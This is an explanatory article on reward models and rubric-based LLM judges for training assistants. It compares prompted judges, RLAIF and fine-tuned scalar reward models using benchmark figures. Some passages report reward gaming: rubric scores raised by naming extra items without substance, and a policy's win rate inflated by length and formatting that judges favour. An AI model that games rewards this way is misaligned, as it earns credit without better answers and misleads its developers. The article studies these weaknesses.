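This is the weighted sum from the first section divided by the total weight. Each score $s_j$ can be either 0 or 1, or the probability of "Yes". The division keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't produce bigger rewards than one with seven. Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).

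With those weights, the router company could write this rubric for the question about restoring factory settings. The three answers and their marks are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, no warning | Short, with warning | Rambling, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct steps | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warns that the reset erases the Wi-Fi name and password | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses at most 40 words | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
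| Avoids unrelated advice | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests writing the settings down | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.67** | **0.92** | **0.59** |
| **Average with groups** | | **0.41** | **0.92** | **0.59** |

With a plain weighted average, the short answer without the warning again scores higher than the rambling one with it. Marking the warning "essential" doesn't make it a requirement, because brevity and staying on topic together carry more weight.

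*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this kind of compensation as the weak point of rubric rewards. It tests this by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculating the reward. Naming one more medical item, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. The paper proposes grouping related criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The last row of the table applies this method, with the steps and the warning as one group and the two criteria about length and relevance as another. The answer without the warning now loses the whole weight of the first group and comes last.

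Weights can also mislead when the criterion scores are probabilities. Suppose the judge's score for brevity goes from 0.1 to 0.9 when an answer becomes short, while its score for the warning goes only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the warning appears. With equal weights, brevity moves the reward four times as much as the warning does. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) found that such differences arise even when the judge correctly tells met criteria from unmet ones.

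A developer can avoid the arithmetic by putting the whole rubric in the judge's prompt and asking for one grade. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and it produced slightly better models in their experiments. But the judge then decides how to weigh the criteria against each other, so the company could no longer find the fault in its rubric by recalculating a column.

### From principles to labels

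Chatbot developers first used prompted judgments mainly to label data for a reward model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train Anthropic's assistant to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles for the judging model to follow, including one to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say.

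In the first stage, a model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. Another language model received them as options (A) and (B), along with a randomly chosen principle, and its probabilities for the two letters became the label. The researchers combined the resulting 182,831 comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness to train one preference model, their name for a reward model. Specifying the new preference took only 16 principles and a few worked examples, but the method still depended on a lot of human feedback, both for the helpfulness labels and for training the assistant that wrote and revised the first answers.

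Keeping the probabilities as "soft" labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. For a pair that the judge prefers with probability $p$, the loss is

$$-p \log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) - (1-p)\log \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

For a label $p$, the training loss is smallest when the gap between the scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. That gap is about 0.41 for a label of 0.6, but with a label of 1, training keeps pushing the scores apart. When the judge reasoned before answering, its probabilities went close to 0 or 1, an effect Wang and colleagues later measured too. Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6.

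Training on labels from a language model became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale et al., 2023) compared such labels directly with human ones, which Constitutional AI had not done. The Google team prompted PaLM 2 with instructions, two responses and sometimes a few labelled examples, and averaged its probabilities over both orders of the responses. They then trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels. People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, and those from the policy trained on human labels 73% of the time. In a direct comparison, people had no clear preference between the two policies.

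### Using the judge directly

Both methods fine-tune a reward model on the judge's preferences, so changing the written principles has no effect until someone relabels the pairs and retrains the model. The reward model also becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change, a problem Lee and colleagues call staleness.

They tried leaving out the reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge grades each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the mean grade,

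$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. With the same small judge in both cases, people preferred the summaries from direct RLAIF to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons: the direct score doesn't lose anything when a second model imitates the judge, and it doesn't go stale. Their experiment can't separate the two.

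The direct method runs the judge on every response the policy writes. A reward model needs the judge only while its developers are collecting labels, which makes a larger judge practical. PaLM 2's largest version agreed with people on 78.0% of summary pairs, compared with 62.7% for the smallest. Lee and colleagues didn't compare a small direct judge with a reward model trained on a large judge's labels, though many developers would face that choice. But with direct scoring, an edit to the prompt takes effect from the next response.

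### Rubrics written for each prompt

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, so a judge given the principle "Mention every risk" must work out what the risks are each time. Shan and Shao describe a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. In their account, a constitution sets out which qualities matter before anyone has seen the prompt, and a rubric then specifies what those qualities mean for that prompt.

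Writing a rubric by hand for each of thousands of prompts would take too long, so developers have language models do it. Gunjal and colleagues gave a strong model each prompt with a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. In their tests, one generic list for all prompts was a worse reward than these specific rubrics. By 2026, Weng and colleagues had dropped the reference answer and worked from the prompts alone, in two steps:

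- A small model classifies the task, and GPT-5 then writes weighted criteria for the prompt. The instructions ask for criteria that a judge can check one at a time, that overlap little, and that can separate good answers from acceptable ones.
- Another model looks in the prompt, not in the rubric, for requirements that a program can test, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and turns them into code.

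They do this once, before training, and reuse the rubric and code for every response to that prompt. All the responses in a GRPO group therefore face the same standard. The first section's example gave equal weight to the rubric score $s_r$, the code result $s_c$ and the overall grade $s_g$. The full formula has an adjustable weight $\alpha$ on the overall grade, which the judge gives without seeing the rubric:

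$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

If a prompt contains nothing that code can test, $s_c$ drops out and the divisor becomes $1 + \alpha$. $\alpha$ shrinks steadily during training. Weng and colleagues reason that an overall impression is more useful early on, and that specific requirements matter more once the answers have improved.

Combining the rubric with an overall grade worked better than using either alone. On a newer version of RewardBench, the rubric alone scored 77.0, and asking the same judge for only a grade scored 80.0. Together they scored 84.7, and adding the code tests raised that to 85.1. A likely reason is that separate criteria miss how the parts of an answer work together, while a judge giving a single grade overlooks particular requirements. The combination also reduces the effect of a weaker rubric writer. When an open model replaced GPT-5 as the rubric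 writer, the rubric-only score fell by 2.0 points and the combined score by only 0.6.

The router company could put its general policy in the instructions to the rubric writer. The writer should then produce a criterion about lost passwords when the question is about a factory reset, and one about not unplugging the router mid-update when the question is about updating its software. The company no longer has to list every risk itself, but it depends on the rubric writer to identify them. If the writer misses a risk, answers get no credit for warning about it, and an answer that includes a twenty-word warning may lose marks for length.

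## How much preference data does each need?

A prompted judge can score responses without any preference pairs, while the largest training sets for fine-tuned reward models contain tens of millions. Between these extremes, developers put a handful of labelled pairs in a judge's prompt, turn a few dozen into written criteria, or train on several thousand to get better rubrics. These counts are hard to compare because they depend on who labelled the pairs, how carefully they were filtered, and how well the underlying model could already judge without them.

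### Twenty-six million pairs

Skywork AI trained its Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scalar reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report collecting 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and keeping 26 million. The pairs already had labels, so most of the work was finding out which labels to trust.

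The first stage ran for eight rounds and produced about a million pairs. Annotators checked some of them under a strict protocol that required a search engine for factual claims and a test run for code. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs. They then went looking for more data like the pairs it found difficult. If the reward model gave the human label a probability $p$, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

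$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Eight new pairs were added for each pair the model ranked wrongly, three for each pair it ranked correctly with probability 0.7, and one for each pair it ranked correctly with probability 0.95. Several language models voted on the labels for the new pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.

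The second stage used no human labour. It kept a pair if the pair's original label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-checked data, and with either the best reward model so far or the group of language models. The project's own annotators therefore checked fewer than a million of the 26 million pairs.

### When more pairs help

Liu and colleagues tested how the number of pairs affects performance, using an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the reward model, but its score kept rising as they added filtered ones. About 290,000 filtered pairs, or 1.8% of the set, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. A competitive reward model can therefore need far fewer than 26 million pairs, although selecting good ones took the whole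 pipeline.

The way people label also matters. In one experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The researchers added each set to the training data of a reward model that scored 71.0.

| What the annotators had | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
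| Also search engines, language models and other tools | 74.2 |

For the router company, this suggests giving staff the product manuals and enough time to check each answer before asking them for more labels.

The starting model also makes a large difference. After training on the same 26 million pairs, the version built on Qwen3-0.6B scored 61.3 on RewardBench 2, where most of the tasks are to pick the best of four responses. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.2, and the one built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1.

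*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons under tighter control. One large reward model supplied all the labels, and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 of them. A formula based on the square root of a logarithm fitted the gains well across model sizes and levels of label noise. However, every prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the smallest set covered only two prompts and the largest a thousand. A company that labels 600 pairs would normally spread them over hundreds of customer questions, so its dataset would not be comparable to the study's set of 600.

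### Criteria from seventy pairs

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang et al., 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method that uses preference pairs to write a rubric without training any weights. It processes the pairs in batches of ten and alternates between two steps.

In the first step, a language model, Qwen3-32B, works on each pair separately. It sees both responses and the label and drafts criteria that would explain the choice. A judge then applies the draft to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. Suppose the router company's staff prefer the rambling answer with the warning to the short one without it. The first draft might be "Prefer clear, concise answers", which would lead the judge to pick the short answer. That contradicts the label, so the next draft might be "A missing warning about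 lost data outweighs poor style."

On HelpSteer3, a dataset labeled by people, the early drafts reproduced 86.1% of the choices, and further revision raised this to 95.8%. With labels from GPT-4, the figures were 93.9% and 99.2%. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 applies labels more uniformly than people do.

The second step removes repetition. An embedding model turns each criterion into a vector so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. The method then adds criteria one at a time, always taking the one that most increases the coding rate,

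$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2} \log \det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|} E^\top E\right)$$

Here $E$ holds the vectors of the chosen criteria, $|R|$ is their number, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance, set to 0.5. The entries of $E^\top E$ measure how similar each pair of criteria is. With vectors of length one, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10, while adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80. Adding a copy to a set of two unrelated criteria lowers the rate from 1.10 to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria. The method stops after two batches in a row that add almost nothing.

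On HelpSteer3 it stopped after seven batches (70 pairs) with about 60 criteria. A final step grouped them under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to the story or context.

The second step compares only the meanings of the criteria and does not use the labels, so a criterion invented to explain one mistaken label could survive because nothing else resembles it. Still, choosing criteria by coding rate worked better than choosing at random, by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The value of checking drafts against the labels is less clear. Revising them without the check was only 0.3 points worse on RewardBench 2, but 2.3 points worse on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can look past style.

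### How much of the score comes from the pairs?

Qwen3-8B with this rubric scores 80.91% on RewardBench 2, while the Skywork model trained from Qwen3-8B scores 78.20%. The table below gives Xie and colleagues' fuller results. Its last column averages scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. JudgeBench is a set of hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

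| Judge or reward model | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, plain prompt | 0 | 74.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, hand-written Arena-Hard prompt | 0 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, raw demonstrations | 5 | 72.6 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Auto-Rubric | 70 | 80.9 | 84.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 from Qwen3-8B | 26 million | 78.2 | 82.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 from Llama-3.1-8B, larger set | up to 40 million | 86.5 | 90.9 |

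Without any preference pairs, the plain judge averages within 0.2 points of the Skywork model trained from the same base. A handwritten prompt made for another benchmark also beats that Skywork model on RewardBench 2. The 70 pairs raise the average by 2.8 points, and the rest of the score comes from Qwen3-8B's earlier training.

The Skywork series also includes a stronger model than the one in the headline. This Llama version, shown in the last row, was trained on the 26 million pairs plus some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed. It averages 6.3 points more than Qwen3-8B with the rubric and 2.1 more than Claude 4 Sonnet with the same rubric.

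Llama-3.1-8B shows even more clearly how much depends on the judge. These are RewardBench 2 scores for two starting models of about the same size.

| Starting model | Prompted only | Rubric from 70 pairs | Trained on 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.4 | 80.9 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 45.4 | 84.1 |

The rubric hardly helps Llama-3.1-8B, which is a poor judge when prompted but becomes the better of the two reward models when trained. Seventy preference pairs can replace millions only if the model can already judge most responses well.

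Two other comparisons limit how much of the result can be attributed to Auto-Rubric itself. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that also extracts written principles from preference pairs, averages 84.5 with Qwen3-8B, almost the same as Auto-Rubric. Auto-Rubric leads by 2.7 points with Qwen3-32B and trails by 1.0 with Qwen3-14B. On RewardBench 2, each prompted verdict was also a majority vote over ten runs, while the scalar model needs only one run. Voting doesn't explain the rubric's benefit, since its lead over the plain judge stayed at 6 to 7 points regardless of the number of votes.

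The rubric is at least stable. Over five repetitions with different samples of pairs, Qwen3-8B averaged 80.8 on RewardBench 2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Using labels from people or from GPT-4 also made little difference. This is reassuring if the aim is a good general judge, but it also suggests that the rubric contains little that is particular to whoever labelled the pairs. Most of its headings are qualities that nearly any reader would ask for. The result is therefore weak evidence about how many pairs a more unusual preference would need.

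Xie and colleagues also used the rubric-guided judge to label pairs for DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these labels and compared it with versions trained on labels from other sources. The table shows win rates against a fixed opponent on two chat benchmarks, before and after a statistical correction for style or length.

| Source of the DPO labels | Arena-Hard | With style control | AlpacaEval | With length control |
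|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| Auto-Rubric judge | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

The policy trained on Skywork's labels wins more often before the correction and less often after it. Part of its advantage therefore came from length or formatting. The rubric specifies concise wording without filler, which probably explains why its policy gains from style control on Arena-Hard.

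But this comparison doesn't test 70 pairs against 26 million. Xie and colleagues took the other policies' figures from an earlier paper. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures and cites the first Skywork reward model, from 2024, so the Skywork labels in the table are probably from that model and not from V2.

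### Why raw examples can hurt

Xie and colleagues tested six judges. Putting five labelled pairs directly into the prompt lowered the averages of five judges by 1.0 to 2.5 points and raised GPT-4o's by 0.9. The written rubric raised all six averages by 1.6 to 4.0 points.

A likely reason is that a label alone doesn't show why one response won, so the judge has to infer which difference mattered and whether it matters for the next prompt. A written criterion supplies that inference, and Auto-Rubric has tested it against at least one label. Kwon and colleagues' result with GPT-3 is consistent with this, since a single labelled example worked well with an explanation and much worse without one.

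Relevance may matter as well, since a pair about poetry is little help in judging a database query. When Liu and colleagues gave their labelling models demonstrations, they picked human-checked pairs similar to the one being labelled. In a test of the first round, labels made without demonstrations improved the starting reward model by only 0.1 points, and using demonstrations added a further 0.9 points. This result is only loosely comparable with Auto-Rubric's, which measured a judge's own accuracy rather than the quality of a reward model trained on its labels. But it shows that raw examples can be useful in a judge's prompt.

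Adding more examples to the prompt may also help. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o grade another model's answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 10, with up to 512 examples in the prompt. Without examples, nearly half of the grades changed between two runs. More examples made the grades more consistent, but the benefit levelled off by 256 examples.

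Each example in that study included a grade and a written reason. Adding more questions and answers without grades or reasons hardly helped. This fits the idea that a judge needs reasons, but the study removed grades and reasons together, so their effects can't be separated. GPT-4o had also produced the grades and reasons itself, in earlier runs without examples, and it decided which explanations were better. The study therefore shows that a judge can become more consistent by reading its own past judgments, but not that it then agrees more closely with people.

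In the Google study of AI labels, Lee and colleagues also added labelled examples to PaLM 2's prompt and found that the effect varied by task. Together, these results give no general reason to expect a few raw pairs to improve a judge of ordinary chat quality. They are weaker evidence about preferences that a judge wouldn't otherwise guess, where an example provides more new information. Ordinary judges also differ from in-context reward models such as Hong and colleagues', which are trained to use demonstrations.

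### Thousands of pairs to learn what to check

Written criteria can also do harm. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) had two 8-billion-parameter models write rubrics and use them to judge difficult pairs from RM-Bench, in which the worse response has the more attractive style. They selected 300 pairs for which a model had written at least one good and one poor rubric, according to GPT-5's grades. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

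| Judge | No rubric | Random rubric | Poor rubric | Good rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B-SFT | 50.3 | 48.3 | 39.6 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0 | 62.4 | 49.3 | 74.7 |

A random rubric made little difference, a good one helped a lot, and a poor one was worse than none. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on whether they separated the better response from the worse, so the grading method itself accounts for part of the difference between good and poor rubrics. The results still show that judges follow a poor rubric even when they would have done better without it.

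Their method, C2, uses 5,000 pairs to train one model to write better rubrics and another to ignore bad ones. No person writes or grades a rubric. For each pair, the untrained judge first gives a margin,

$$m = \log P(\text{correct response}) - \log P(\text{wrong response})$$

The base model then writes 16 rubrics, and the judge computes a new margin with each. Suppose the judge gives the correct response a probability of 0.6 with no rubric, so that $m = 0.41$. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 counts as helpful ($m = 1.39$), and one that lowers it to 0.3 counts as misleading ($m = -0.85$). One that lowers it only to 0.55 is neither, because the judge still favors the correct response. The strongest helpful and misleading rubrics form preference pairs, and the rubric writer trains on these pairs with DPO. The judge trains with GRPO to pick the better response and to predict whether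 the rubric is helpful. In use, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, it compares the responses again without one.

These are the average accuracies on the same four benchmarks that Xie and colleagues used.

| Training and rubrics | Tulu3-8B-SFT | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no rubric | 45.3 | 75.0 |
| Trained to judge on 5,000 pairs, no rubric | 55.0 | 74.7 |
| The same, with its base model's rubrics | 52.8 | 75.6 |
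| The same, with Qwen3-32B's rubrics | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| C2, from the same 5,000 pairs | 58.3 | 78.5 |

Qwen3-8B gained nothing from training directly on 5,000 verdicts, but gained 3.5 points when the same labels were used to teach it about rubrics. Both kinds of training helped the weaker Tülu model, but using rubrics from a larger model helped it much more and required no extra labels. C2 also relies on learning from misleading rubrics, and removing them lowered Qwen3-8B's average on three of the benchmarks from 83.5 to 80.7.

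The first row also shows that scores from different papers can be hard to compare. Untrained Qwen3-8B averages 75.0 here and 81.8 in Xie and colleagues' table, a difference more than twice the gain from the 70 pairs. The benchmarks have the same names, but Kawabata and Sugawara left out one part of RewardBench 2 and, on JudgeBench, counted a verdict only if it was right in both orders.

Xu and colleagues also train a rubric writer and a judge, both based on Qwen3-8B, in a method called Rubric-ARM. The models first imitate synthetic rubrics and judgments. They then take turns training on preference labels with GRPO, with one model held fixed while the other learns. The judge earns a reward for picking the labelled winner, and the writer earns one when its rubric leads the judge to that winner. The judge trains first in each cycle because the writer can't learn much from unreliable verdicts.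 Training the writer first lowered the final average from 74.8 to 72.4.

On a set of benchmarks that mostly test chat and instruction following, Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9 when it wrote and applied its own rubrics without fine-tuning. Rubric-RM, an earlier system trained only by imitation, averaged 70.1, and Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8. The training data came from OpenRubrics, a synthetic collection of rubrics and preference pairs, which Xie and colleagues report contains 35,700 pairs. When Xu and colleagues used Rubric-ARM to label pairs for DPO, the resulting policy had a 59.5% win rate on Arena-Hard with style control, compared with 57.0% for Auto-Rubric.

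Rubric-ARM's gains did not carry over to a harder test. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on RubricBench, where the responses in each pair are hard to tell apart and often have misleading surface features. It judged 48.6% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 61.0%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with rubrics it wrote itself. With rubrics that people had written for each prompt, GPT-OSS-120B scored 83.1%.

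Sun and colleagues argue that models write rubrics that describe a good answer in general. Questions like "Is it clear?" and "Is it complete?" don't help if both answers are clear and complete. They instead ask a language model what separates the two responses in each pair, and collect the answers into a bank of about a thousand criteria. Their method then learns from 36,591 pairs which criteria to apply to which prompts and how to weight them, concentrating on pairs it still gets wrong or only narrowly right. GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% with these criteria, almost the same as with the human-written ones. Collecting the criteria by asking "what makes a good response?" instead lowered the score by 9.3 points, and giving the chosen criteria equal weight lowered it by 18.5.

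The second figure suggests that large numbers of pairs can be useful even when the criteria are written in plain language. A few examples can show that a warning and a short answer both matter, but many more comparisons may be needed to determine how to weigh one against the other. Sun and colleagues didn't test how few pairs would be enough.

The benefit also depends heavily on the test. The criteria learned from the same 36,591 pairs added 27.6 points on test pairs chosen to be hard for such judges, but only 0.2 on average across RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 87.0 with no rubric and 87.2 with the criteria. The Skywork model averaged 90.3 on those three benchmarks.

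### What a 370,000-fold saving counts

Xie and colleagues report a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data, which is 26 million pairs divided by 70. This ratio compares the pairs each method used for its final step, not the data each would need to reach a given accuracy. Skywork's developers used 26 million pairs because that many were available, and their own experiments produced a strong reward model with 290,000. The same division can't give a meaningful figure for the prompted Qwen3-8B, which comes within 0.2 points of the Skywork model's average with no pairs.

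Both systems in the headline comparison start from Qwen3-8B, so both benefit from the data already used to train it. The scalar model's new head still has to learn from the preference pairs what makes a response better. The prompted judge can already follow instructions, check claims and write a verdict, so the 70 pairs only have to adjust it. Auto-Rubric also relies on the earlier training of Qwen3-32B, which writes the criteria. The ratio leaves out all of this earlier data, but the judge's performance depends on it. With the same rubric, Llama-3.1-8B, whose earlier training didn't produce a good judge, scores only 45.4.

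The saving in new labels is still real, and new labels are the expensive part for the router company. Its staff could label 70 pairs in a day or two, but they could not label millions. Even if the company wrote its judge's prompt without any labels, it would need some to test the judge. If a judge agrees with the staff on 80% of 70 test pairs, its true accuracy could easily be nine points higher or lower. Narrowing that margin to four points takes almost 400 pairs, more than five times as many as Auto-Rubric used to write its criteria.

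## Which agrees better with people, and which trains a better model?

If the router company tests a judge on 70 labelled pairs, it learns how often the judge agrees with its staff, but not whether training on the judge's scores would produce a better support assistant. The two responses in a test pair often come from different models, or one is plainly wrong, whereas the responses a judge compares during training are often much alike.

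### What the benchmarks measure

Most published comparisons use four benchmarks, which differ in what makes one response better than another.

- RewardBench 2 mostly asks for the best of four responses. Its six categories are factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, focus (whether the answer is relevant to the question) and ties, where several answers are equally good.
- RM-Bench has each better and worse response in three styles, which makes nine pairings per prompt. The hard pairings are those in which style favours the worse response.
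- JudgeBench pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one to each of its hard questions.
- Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The other has 2,555 questions with checkable answers and 32 attempts at each question.

Only the PPE votes record what ordinary users liked. In the other tests, one response is usually better for a reason anyone could defend. A high score on them shows that a judge can find mistakes, but not that it matches people's preferences in tone, length or detail.

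### Agreement with people's choices

When *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE, the best prompted judges agreed with users' votes slightly more often than the best fine-tuned reward model did. GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of the votes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 67.3%, compared with 66.6% for the fine-tuned Athene-RM-70B. Combining several prompted judges raised agreement only to 68.6%, probably because users often disagree with one another.

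On the questions with checkable answers, the best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, picked the correct response 69% of the time, and the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so 68% of the time. Claude's accuracy fell to 59% with a different standard prompt, so the choice of prompt mattered much more than the choice between the two models.

Newer RewardBench 2 scores from Weng and colleagues show clearer differences between kinds of task. Their reward combines a rubric, an overall grade and code tests.

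| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, overall grade only | The same model, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.2 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 71.0 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 92.2 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 77.7 | 82.7 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
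| **Overall** | **84.1** | **79.5** | **80.0** | **85.1** |

The scalar model leads on safety and focus. What counts as a safe answer is partly a convention, which a model can learn from many labelled examples. The prompted judges lead on mathematics, probably because they can work through a calculation before giving a verdict, while a scalar model has to score the answer in one pass. Prompted judges also improve when their underlying models do, so judges built on newer models would probably score higher.

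Scalar models used to be easy to mislead with style, but they have improved. On the hard pairings in RM-Bench, an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 42.1%, worse than guessing. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table scores 86.5%, compared with 69.5% for a prompted GPT-4.1.

### A rubric for each comparison

OpenRS, an Alibaba system described in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has the strongest published results for a prompted judge on these benchmarks. For every pair of responses, a general language model lists how the two differ, then writes a new rubric of weighted criteria about those differences. The model gives a verdict from −2 to 2 on each criterion, and a program takes the weighted average.

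Suppose OpenRS compares the rambling router answer that includes the warning with the short answer that omits it. If the warning has weight 5 and a verdict of +2, and brevity has weight 3 and a verdict of −2, the score is (10 − 6)/8 = 0.5, which favours the rambling answer. Criteria that both answers meet equally well don't need to appear.

In OpenRS, the model chooses and weights the criteria by following a written guideline, which Jia and colleagues call a meta-rubric. Experts wrote the first version. A second language model proposed additions, deletions and changes, and the search kept the versions whose judgments agreed best with human labels on about 2,000 pairs. OpenRS therefore uses preference data, although it doesn't train a judge.

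With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the judge, this refinement raised agreement with the Chinese-language votes in PPE from 74.6% for the experts' version to 82.3% for the final version. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 79.6%. Writing the rubric from the prompt, without using the responses, gave 75.5%. This fits the finding from Support Vector Rubrics that criteria describing a good answer in general often fail to separate two good answers.

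Jia and colleagues also compared OpenRS with a scalar model built from the same base model, Qwen3-8B.

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE, Chinese votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 from Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 76.4 |
| OpenRS with Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 from Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 79.6 |
| OpenRS with Qwen3-235B-A22B | 90.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 82.3 |

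With Qwen3-8B, OpenRS averages 82.6 and the Skywork model 77.6. OpenRS scores higher on the two benchmarks that depend most on finding errors and lower on users' votes. Within RewardBench 2, it leads by 16 points on mathematics but trails by 42 on focus and 22 on precise instructions.

This comparison matches model size but not computation. For each RM-Bench prompt, the scalar model scores six responses in one pass each. OpenRS makes 18 written comparisons, because it judges all nine pairings in both orders.

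The scoring also seems to favour OpenRS, which can leave a pair undecided, whereas a scalar model almost always has to pick a winner. OpenRS does this when swapping the order of the two responses reverses its verdict. With Qwen3-8B, this happened on 28.3% of the Chinese votes, where its reported accuracy was 73.5%. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least some undecided pairs weren't counted as errors. If the reported accuracy covers only decided pairs, giving half credit for undecided ones would lower the average for OpenRS from 82.6 to about 77, no better than the Skywork model's. OpenRS would still have a large lead on JudgeBench and a small one on RM-Bench. The average of the 235-billion-parameter version would fall from 89.4 to about 85, roughly one point above the Skywork Llama model's.

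### Unfamiliar tasks

In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuned judges could match or beat GPT-4 on tests similar to their training data, but did worse than GPT-4 on other kinds of tests. They concluded that such a judge behaves as a task-specific classifier.

Some scalar models still score well on a benchmark but often disagree with people. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 72.5 on RewardBench 2 but agrees with only 43.3% of the Chinese votes. Jia and colleagues also had people compare two responses to each of 1,000 questions and 1,000 writing requests from real users. The same model agreed with people on 29.7% of the writing requests.

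| Judge or reward model | Chinese votes | Users' questions | Users' writing requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 from Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6 | 64.0 | 76.3 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B, trained to reason first | 76.3 | 73.1 | 84.3 |
| OpenRS with Qwen3-235B-A22B | 82.3 | 74.4 | 82.9 |

The Skywork model does much worse on the users' questions than on the votes. RM-R1, a fine-tuned judge that writes out its reasoning, shows a smaller drop and has the highest score on writing. These results suggest that training a judge does not have to limit it to one kind of task, though Jia and colleagues consider the results on their own two sets preliminary, and the models differ greatly in size.

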